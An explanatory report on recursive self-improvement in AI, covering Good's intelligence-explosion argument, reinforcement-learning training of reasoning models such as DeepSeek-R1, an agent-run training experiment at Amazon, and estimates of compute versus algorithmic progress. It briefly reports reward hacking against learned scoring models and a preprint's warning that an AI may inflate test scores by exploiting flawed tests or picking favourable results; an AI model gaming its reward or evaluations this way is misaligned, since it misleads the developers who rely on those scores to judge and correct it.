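# Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: Reasoning Models, Compute, Design and the Case for Slowing Down

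## What recursive self-improvement is and what goes into building an AI model

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. The idea is about sixty years old, but for most of that time it was discussed mainly by philosophers, science-fiction writers and a small circle of researchers. It became practical once large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, could write working software, because much of the work of building a language model is writing software and running experiments with it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's model research. According to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press report, "leading" means that Claude can complete most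 of a task from a general instruction while people supervise it. It is still unclear whether each improvement would keep leading to further ones, and how fast the process would go if it did.

### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an essay usually dated to 1965, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument itself takes up one paragraph, and it comes apart into steps:

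1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine is better than any human at designing machines, and it can design one better than itself.
4. The same holds for the machine that it designs, and for the one after that.
5. Therefore there will be an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

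Step 3 moves quickly, and the philosopher David Chalmers filled it in. As Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put it, a machine that people built lies within the range of what people can design. Anything better than people at design can go beyond that range, so it can go beyond itself. Chalmers also added an escape clause. The conclusion holds only in the absence of "defeaters", which are disasters, a lack of will to go on, and active prevention. (A deliberate slowdown would count as one.)

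Even if steps 1 to 4 are true, they establish only that there would be an endless series of better machines, and the total improvement could still be small. If the first redesign adds 10 points of ability, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, the machines get better forever but never gain more than 20 points. Good's argument for an explosion also needs the premise that each improvement makes the next at least as easy, which is the premise people dispute.

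Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, framed the dispute in terms of a number, k, from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) applies the same idea to thinking by asking how much further improvement each unit of improvement produces once an AI has put it back into research. If k is below 1, the process dies out, like the series that stops at 20. If k is slightly above 1, the process grows steadily, much as the world economy has, and if k is far above 1, it explodes.

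Yudkowsky's reactor example also shows why the length of a cycle matters. The first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late. Had k been 1.0006 without counting those delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same arithmetic applies to self-improvement, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds resemble uranium. A loop that must wait months for each new model improves far more slowly than one that takes a day, even if each cycle brings the same gain.

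The evidence on k in this older literature is indirect. Yudkowsky points to human evolution, which did not need exponentially more selection to get from one hominid to a much cleverer one. But *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that good ideas get harder to find in almost every field. Its main example is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by adding labour and money. I think both sides of the debate usually read this example too quickly. An eighteen-fold rise in effort was enough to produce some twenty doublings, and in recursive self-improvement the AI being improved also supplies the research effort.

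A January 2018 blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, used chess to make the sceptical case about recursive self-improvement. For more than thirty years, chess programs' Elo ratings rose almost linearly while computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially. If machine design works the same way, so that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its present level, then after a time T it will reach roughly T log T, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8 again, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Whether returns diminish therefore depends partly on the scale used, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

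Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on a shared blog in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky expected high returns because an AI can reinvest its gains in a larger, faster or better-designed mind, which no human inventor has been able to do. Hanson answered that innovation comes in many small pieces from many places, that a capable AI would owe its ability mainly to accumulated knowledge and computing power, and that no single design would let one project outrun everyone else. He accepted that growth could become very fast worldwide but disputed a "local" explosion, in which one small team's AI overtakes the rest of the world within weeks.

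Hanson's predictions have since had mixed results. He said that an AI would have to inherit big chunks of what humans already know, and language models do. He also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and that claim has held up less well. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a later version of Hanson's case, in which he added that better algorithms seem to follow from better hardware. If he is right, an AI limited to its existing chips would find fewer improvements than Yudkowsky supposed.

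### Weak and strong recursion

Good imagined machines doing the designing by themselves. What AI companies do today is more mixed, and Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, proposed two terms for the difference in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in November 2026. Weak recursion is when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the rails for the next stretch of line. Strong recursion is when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously. Ball knows of no case of it in history. (Even people don't qualify, on his account, since parents do not design their children's brains.)

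Ball was responding to a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. He suspects that human researchers very often specify those tasks, working towards objectives that human managers chose. He therefore reads the study as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion.

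People who accept all of those facts can still disagree about whether RSI "has begun", because they define it differently. Fortune reported that some leading companies count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others count only full autonomy. RSI began years ago under the broad definition, since developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, notes. It hasn't begun under the narrow one, although Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, sees steady movement towards it in Anthropic's figures. A preprint from researchers in China, which Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* described in October 2026, replaces the yes-or-no question with five levels, from development led by people to systems that need very little human involvement.

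Ball distinguishes weak from strong loops by who does the work, not by whether the work compounds. A weak loop, with people involved in every decision, could still speed up progress a great deal, and Ball thinks the coming year could bring faster gains than any so far. A strong loop could also stall for lack of good ideas.

### What goes into a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers inside a fixed pattern of calculations. Training adjusts the numbers until the model predicts text well, and further training then rewards it for solving problems. A company that wants to make a better one needs:

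- training compute, the arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training the model;
- experiment compute, the computing power that researchers spend on trying out ideas, often on smaller models, before they commit to a full training run;
- inference compute, the computing power that it takes to run a finished model, including when the model works as a research agent;
- research labour, from people and increasingly from AI agents, to propose experiments, write the code and judge the results;
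- data, meaning the text, code and problems from which the model learns;
- design, which covers the architecture of the network, the training method and the choice and preparation of the data.

The three kinds of compute compete because a company can often use the same chips for any of them. They are also easy to confuse. METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration it found at Anthropic, but Hyperdimensional points out that inference compute, which runs the AI agents that do the research, has grown enormously too. Some of what looks like cleverer research may be the result of using more inference compute.

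Design and training compute can stand in for each other, and researchers express this with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain from design since a reference date

In a hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 and another with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. By then, its methods have improved enough that it could reproduce the 2024 model with a fifth of the original compute. The new model's effective compute is therefore 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is fifty times the 2024 figure. A factor of ten comes from more compute and a factor of five from better design. Even if the company had not increased its compute, better design would have raised its effective compute fivefold.

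That last possibility matters for the argument about RSI because building chip factories takes years, and sceptics have often argued that hardware would therefore slow any explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a loop in which AI systems use existing hardware and find better architectures, training methods, data and "scaffolding" (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). In the formula, the first factor stays fixed while the second rises. The formula simplifies by treating the gain from design as one number, when a new method may save a lot of compute in a large training run and almost none in a small one.

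### The loop, and where it can break

The loop starts when a company finishes a better model and runs many copies of it as research agents. The agents and the staff together get more research done, and some of that research turns up better designs. The company trains its next model with those designs, which get more effective compute out of the same chips, and the result is a better research agent.

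A better model may not produce more useful research. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, observes that recent gains owe much to a training method that rewards answers a computer can check, which suits mathematics and code better than choosing a research question. He describes an experiment in which agents tackled questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at picking hypotheses, using feedback and recognising when an approach had failed and they should start again. If these skills do not improve along with coding, people will have to keep supplying them, and self-improvement will go only as fast as those people can work.

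Design improvements may also fail to keep pace with the amount of research. Agents can propose a thousand changes overnight, but each one has to be tested, which uses experiment compute. The easy discoveries may also come first, as Thorstad expects. When developers turn a design into a model, a change that worked in a small test can disappoint in a large one, and a full training run takes time however quickly the agents found the design. Finally, a gain in effective compute may add only a little research ability, which is the concern illustrated by the chess example.

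Any of these weak links can slow the loop enough to bring k below 1 without stopping it outright. AI then speeds up research for a while, but the process doesn't sustain itself.

### Two yardsticks

To say that progress has sped up, one needs a measure of progress. Two of them come up constantly.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The method estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. In September 2026 Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167, while GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126. The points have no meaning outside the index and, as with Elo, a steady rise in points does not show that the underlying ability is growing steadily. A rise from 150 to 160 may be a smaller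 practical advance than a rise from 130 to 140.

METR's time horizon uses a more tangible unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR estimates this time for a set of tasks, mostly in software, has the model try the same tasks, and works out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In May 2026 it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The measure thus reached its limit just as models became most relevant to recursive self-improvement. Even with a 16-hour horizon, a model can't be relied on to do two days of a researcher's work unsupervised, because it fails half the time at that length, and METR's tasks have clear instructions and a clear test of success, which research problems often lack.

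## How reasoning models are trained, and whether they can train their successors

Companies can easily measure a model's performance on tasks with a clear test of success, and they can also train a model on those tasks automatically. A computer can check whether an answer is right or a program passes its tests, so it can score millions of attempts without anyone reading them. Developers use this automatic scoring to train reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before they answer. In this method, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

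The method matters for recursive self-improvement because the model writes much of its own training material. People supply the problems and the answers to check against, but the model writes the worked solutions. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats improvement through data as a mechanism of recursion separate from AI that improves the code and blueprints of its successors. If each model could write better training material for the next one than it was trained on itself, progress could continue for a while without new design ideas.

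### Eight attempts at one problem

The Chinese company DeepSeek set out the method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek began with a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text, and repeated this cycle thousands of times:

1. The model writes a group of separate attempts at one problem. They differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. A program scores each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
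3. The program works out how far each score lies above or below the group's average.
4. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model so that attempts above the average become more probable and attempts below it less probable.

DeepSeek calls the distance from the average the "advantage" of an attempt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and the standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread.

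Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Training therefore reinforces each rare success three times as strongly as it discourages each common failure. On an easier problem, with six right attempts out of eight, a right answer gets +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73.

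If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the method needs problems that the model solves some of the time. When the chance of success is 1% per attempt, only about one in thirteen groups of eight contains a success. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, got better results when they left out groups whose attempts all got the same score, and when they stopped using a problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. As the model improves, fewer problems in a set remain useful for training, and someone has to find harder ones.

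The formula also assigns one number to a whole attempt. If a solution happens to reach the right answer despite a faulty step, training reinforces that step as much as the sound ones. Researchers hope that such accidents cancel out over many attempts.

### What the training did for DeepSeek's model

DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps and sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, about 5.3 million attempts in total. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over that run. Taking the most common answer among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's score.

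DeepSeek called this version R1-Zero because it had gone straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning, without the usual stage of imitating worked examples. Its answers grew steadily longer during training without any instruction to think for longer, presumably because longer attempts were right more often. It also began to recheck its work. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became common in its reasoning, typically just before it went back over a step. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training, the answers abruptly became longer and more accurate.

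R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese within a chain of reasoning. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. The extra stages greatly improved programming but barely improved contest mathematics. The AIME score fell to 59.0% after the model imitated a few thousand readable examples, recovered to 74.0% after reinforcement learning, and ended at 79.8%. The rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site, rose from 1,444 for R1-Zero to 2,029 for R1, or from about the 80th percentile of competitors to the 96th.

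### Turning thinking time into training data

The AIME results show the basis for a training loop specific to reasoning models. R1-Zero was right 77.9% of the time when it answered once, and its most common answer out of sixteen was right 86.7% of the time. With more inference compute, the same model can produce better answers. A developer can collect those answers and train the next model to give them at the first attempt. That model then starts from a higher level and may do better still with more thinking time.

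The method is older than the current generation of reasoning models. Zelikman and colleagues presented a version called the Self-Taught Reasoner in *STaR* (2022). As *EpiCaR* (2026) describes it, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question, and the program keeps only the reasoning that led to the right answer. When the model gets a question wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and has to write reasoning that leads to it. The developers then train the model on both kinds of solution and repeat the process. On some tests, the gains matched those from training a model 30 times larger, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

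STaR only worked with models above a certain size. The older model GPT-2 was right too seldom to produce useful training material, even on arithmetic. STaR also had trouble with yes-or-no questions, because a model can get half of them right by guessing, so bad reasoning passes the filter. *EpiCaR* adds that this kind of training often harms calibration, which is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A model doing research needs good calibration to notice when an approach has failed.

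STaR also discarded every failed attempt, although failures can be useful for training. A successor called V-STaR used them to train a second model to judge solutions. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* credits this method with gains of 4% to 17% on common programming and mathematics tests. Reinforcement learning with the group formula uses failures more directly, since every wrong attempt in a mixed group has a negative advantage.

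DeepSeek trained R1 partly on answers generated by an intermediate version of the model, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover R1. DeepSeek selected the best of many candidate answers and mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 training examples. The AIME score rose from 74.0% to 78.1% at this stage. DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on R1's reasoning, a practice known as distillation, and these beat the ordinary versions of the same models.

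Distillation mostly moves ability from a strong model to a weaker one. It reduces the compute needed for good reasoning, so a company can run more research agents on the same chips, but it doesn't produce a model better than the teacher. To do that, the teacher has to produce answers by thinking longer that it couldn't produce at its normal pace, and there has to be a way to separate the good answers from the bad. Treating the most common answer as correct works only if the model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next. If the model made the same mistake in most attempts, it would train its successor to repeat that mistake.

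### How gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out what happens when a developer simply does more reinforcement learning. (A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour.) They found that the share of problems solved follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute that yields half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

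In a hypothetical example, a model starts out solving 20% of the problems, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. After 10,000 GPU-hours it solves 40%. Doubling the compute raises this to 46.7%, and three more doublings raise it to 52.0%, 55.6% and 57.6%. The last doubling takes another 80,000 GPU-hours and adds two percentage points.

The ceiling holds only for a given model, set of problems and method, and Khatri and colleagues were able to raise it. Using a more precise number format in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model think for longer also raised it, although progress was slower at first. A larger model overtook their standard one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Other changes, such as the order in which the model saw the problems, mainly affected how fast it approached the ceiling.

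Some methods that looked best in short runs did worse in long ones, so an AI agent that tests ideas only in short runs could choose the wrong ones. To address this, Khatri and colleagues fit a curve to the early part of a run and extrapolate. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the result at 100,000 quite closely. But most of their forecasts cover about one doubling, so they don't show that anyone can predict the result of a tenfold increase.

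*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the forecasts but a less firm one about the shape of the curve. The curve tends to flatten only at amounts of compute beyond most training budgets. Before that, a simpler rule, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, fits about as well. Forecasts from either rule were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics and less reliable in programming and planning. The simpler rule has no ceiling, but further gains still require steeply increasing compute. If gaining ten points takes ten times the starting compute, gaining twenty takes a hundred times.

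Developers could make such increases at first because reinforcement learning used so little compute to begin with. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for pre-training, the earlier stage in which the model learns to predict text. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. A tenfold increase from R1-Zero's level would bring reinforcement learning to 37.5% of pre-training compute. A second tenfold increase would bring it to nearly four times pre-training compute, which would require a much larger total budget.

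This arithmetic underlies a forecast in *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026. The post attributes much of the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, and predicts a return to the older, slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending. It also cites the philosopher Toby Ord for a rival explanation with a similar outcome, that progress sped up mainly because models spent longer thinking when used. If Ord is right, the progress also brings a recurring cost, because a company pays for training once but pays for thinking time whenever the model runs. That cost adds up for a company with thousands of research agents.

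Neither explanation has had a clean test in 2026. METR's measure showed the speed-up most clearly, but it reached its limit with Claude Mythos Preview, so it would not show a slowdown beyond that point. The forecast also assumes that methods stay roughly the same, but the jump from 0.52 to 0.61 came from a change in method that required little compute.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

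Even with unlimited compute, reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already does occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better with a large number of attempts. This held in several model families and in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models' reasoning also lay within the range of what the base models already produced. They conclude that the base model limits what this training can achieve.

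Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves problem X in 10% of attempts and problem Y in 1%, and after training it solves X in 90% of attempts and Y in none.

| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success with 1 attempt | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average success with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for answering X. But every attempt it makes at Y now fails, so Y gives no training signal, and a successor that learned only from the model's output would probably be unable to solve Y too. Repeating this process would make each generation more reliable on a narrower range of problems, until improvement stopped.

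DeepSeek's own account lends this some support. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the base model had seen a lot of worked mathematics and code during pre-training, so it could generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in that data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may therefore owe some of its reasoning habits to people and earlier AI systems, even though DeepSeek gave it no examples to imitate after pre-training.

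The main reply is that the training runs were too short. Liu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. They used a mixture of tasks and took steps to keep the model's output varied. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, the model found solution strategies beyond its base model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can extend a model's abilities, using a curriculum, meaning a planned order of problems. Either approach could plausibly work because training changes which solutions the model occasionally finds, so a strategy that was too rare to find at the start may come within reach after the model has mastered easier ones.

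Counting a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds can also overstate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Lucky guesses matter much less in programming, where a solution has to pass tests, but Yue and colleagues found the same pattern there.

The two sides may both be right about the runs they studied. Short runs mostly make existing abilities more reliable, and longer runs that preserve variety may extend them. The evidence for the longer runs comes largely from a small model, which had more room to improve than a leading one. Even if training only makes existing abilities more reliable, that matters for recursive self-improvement, since a research agent that finds a good experiment in half its attempts is far more useful than one that finds it once in two hundred. But that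 improvement happens only once, and continued self-improvement requires a source of new abilities. Yue and colleagues identify one in distillation, which can give a model reasoning patterns that it lacked. Those patterns come from a stronger teacher, so distillation can't supply them to the best model in the world.

### When no program can check the answer

DeepSeek relied on fixed rules for scoring because it expected a trained scoring model to lead to reward hacking. For tasks such as writing, where no rule can tell a good answer from a bad one, developers usually train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. Reward hacking occurs when the model in training finds answers that get higher scores from the second model without being any better. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used such preference scores for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found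 that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. For tasks without a reliable score, it paid people to write examples and did only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

Slow checks are a problem even when they are accurate. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 improved little on those tasks as a result. Research on AI models is also slow to check because the tests are training runs, and there is no automatic score for whether a research question is worthwhile. Yang, a researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), thinks AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. He says developers still have to check its code line by line because it too often invents something that does not work.

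*DeepSeek-R1* nevertheless predicts that machines trained this way will surpass people at any task that a program can check effectively. Much of AI development nearly fits this description, because a better training recipe eventually leads to a higher benchmark score. Researchers have therefore tried putting AI agents in charge of the recipe.

### An experiment without people in the loop

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) let AI agents run the later training stages of Nemotron, an open NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters. The goal was to do well in a public logic-puzzle contest with a leaderboard. In each of four rounds, eight coding agents worked in parallel. One reran the standard recipe to show how much results vary by chance, while the other seven tried changes to the data or the training settings. Another agent then compared their results and rewrote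 the search instructions for the next round. People built the starting recipe but did not intervene after that.

| Round | Internal test score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe, made by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87. The agents' model ranked eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, but the gains from round to round were small: two points, two points, one point and one point.

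In the third round, the agents raised the internal score to a record, mostly by improving from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82 on a type of puzzle with equations, but the leaderboard score barely moved. For the fourth round, the coordinating agent asked instead for changes that might lower the internal score but would raise the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues regard this as a real discovery about how to do the research, and it is more interesting than the final rank. However, it depended on the leaderboard as an outside check, because without one an internal score of 0.93 would have looked like a breakthrough.

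The leaderboard also guided the search, so the final 0.86 was not measured on problems kept out of that search. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the campaign only once, with one base model and one benchmark. They report that by the second round, chance variation between runs was already large enough to make small internal gains untrustworthy, and the same caution applies to the last one-point gain. The agents also trained versions with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but there was no human result to compare them with.

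Other automated training systems have had the same measurement problem. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a loop that stalls when its feedback goes stale, since a flat score may mean that the model has stopped improving or that the test no longer detects the improvement. When progress stops, the system changes what the loop observes. *EvoTrainer* (2026) lets agents revise the diagnostic tools along with the training recipe. On one set of software tasks, it reports a result 4.39 points higher than that of a human-designed recipe.

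A-Evolve-Training also differs from Good's chain of machines in that the improved Nemotron model wasn't used to do the research. Every round restarted from the same recipe and base model, which people had checked, so improvements didn't build directly on each other. Only the written search instructions and a log of findings carried over. Shi and colleagues had first tried having specialised agents build on one another's unfinished work, but this failed because unnoticed variations piled up along with the intended changes.

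*The Last AI Built by Humans*, the September 2026 preprint with the five-level scheme, discusses this experiment. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which credits the scheme to Duan and colleagues, says the levels range from carrying out improvements at the bottom to improving the process of improvement at the top. At the levels in between, systems become better at finding their own weaknesses and working out remedies, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. The agents at Amazon did some of each, and even revised their own search policy, but they worked under higher-level rules that people had written and that the agents could not change.

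Peter Bentley, a professor at University College London, doubts that such experiments lead towards full self-improvement. He points out that systems that improve through feedback have existed for decades, and that it is much harder to build an AI that does research, develops its own training and hardware, and tests the results in the real world. The preprint warns that an AI may raise its test scores by exploiting flaws in the tests or by picking favourable results. John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, says earlier attempts to have models train new models brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replies, in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), that companies are now much closer to such leaps.

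*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test that would help settle this. An AI system first has to contribute to building its successor. The successor then has to achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a larger one with the same resources. Reaching the old level with less work doesn't count. A-Evolve-Training could not pass, because the model it improved was never used to improve anything. To run the test, someone would have to let the new model direct the next campaign, give it the same chips and the same number of rounds, and compare its gains with those of the agents that trained it.

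## How much of past progress came from compute and how much from design

AI agents can speed up the search for better designs far more than they can speed up the building of chip factories. The prospects for recursive self-improvement are therefore better if developers improved past models mainly through better design than if they did so mainly by buying more chips.

Training compute is the easier of the two to track. It has grown about 5× a year in the largest training runs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and if this went on until 2030, developers could train models with about 3,000 times as much compute as today. To measure design, researchers ask how much less compute it takes to reach the same score a year later. If a third of the compute is enough, design has improved 3×. With training compute up 5× as well, effective compute grows 15-fold in that year. Logarithms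 turn the multiplication into an addition, which makes it possible to divide up the credit:

log 15 = log 5 + log 3

design's share = log 3 / log 15 = 41%

If design improves 6× a year instead, effective compute grows 30× and design's share is 53%. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes an even split, which would mean design also improves 5× a year.

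The yearly rate of design progress matters more for recursive self-improvement than design's share of past progress. With no new chips, a rate of 3× a year would raise effective compute 9-fold in two years, and 6× would raise it 36-fold. Published estimates of the rate range from under 2× to 60×, and at 60× effective compute would rise 3,600-fold in two years.

### Inferring the rate from published models

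Nobody pays for a huge training run with an outdated recipe, so researchers can't directly test how old designs perform with modern amounts of compute. Instead, they compare models that developers have already released. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predict the next word in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text.

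They started from a scaling law, a formula in which the prediction error L falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D grow. They then let the passage of time reduce the error as well:

L = (A / N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year. A, B, α and β describe how much a larger model and more data help, while a and b describe how fast the error falls each year when size and data stay the same. The ratio b/β is the rate at which a given amount of data becomes more useful, and a/α is the corresponding rate for parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two rates add. If better methods doubled the value of each parameter every 24 months and of each piece of data every 12 months, they would double the value of compute every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

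The estimated doubling time for gains from design was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×, and people usually quote it as 3×. Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a 22,000-fold gain from design, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. On a log scale, compute therefore accounted for about 58% of the combined growth.

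Ho and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the fall in prediction error itself, by averaging its effect over every order in which the factors could be added. By this method, larger models and datasets account for 81% of the improvement from a 2012 network to GPT-3, and better methods for 19%. Compute's share ranged from 60% to 95% across their comparisons.

The 22,000-fold figure needs some caution, because nobody has observed a saving that large. Ho and colleagues found no pair of models in their data that showed one. Compute and methods also improved together, so a statistical fit can easily attribute gains from one to the other. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this happened. Published models suggest a much smaller benefit from extra data than controlled experiments do. The formula divides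 by that benefit, so underestimating it makes progress in methods look too fast. Whitfill roughly estimates that this overstates the rate ninefold. If that applied to the whole yearly rate, 3× would shrink to about 1.13×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by a co-author of the 2024 paper, concedes that the objection may be devastating.

A later study dealt with part of this problem by measuring the benefit of compute separately. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They related the score C to training compute F:

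C = k · log F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the design. The estimate of k comes from families of models that differ in size but share a training recipe, so design can't explain their differences in score. Only three families, all from Meta's LLaMA series and with four models each, had enough data. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

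The result depends heavily on which model family k comes from. It is 4× a year with k from LLaMA 2 and 20× with k from LLaMA 3.1, because a smaller benefit from compute means more of the improvement is attributed to design. Across the three families the range is 1× to 50×. The same data also give design's share directly. Leading models gained 0.55 points a year, and about 0.3 points (54%) would have come without any growth in compute. But the 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so design's share could be a fifth to nine-tenths.

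### Catching up is cheaper than leading

The highest published figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. It uses capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line implies a gain of 16× a year. An average weighted toward the levels the author trusts more implies about 60×, which means the compute needed to reach a given level halves every two months. The author forecasts a lower gain of about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

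These figures describe how quickly others can match a capability that already exists. They matter for caps on training compute, which would have to fall at the same pace. But some of the shortcuts others use, such as learning from a stronger model, aren't available to a company at the frontier. Epoch AI describes an early case of distillation in which the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with only 3% of the compute. An estimate that counts only the small model's compute attributes that whole reduction in compute to better design.

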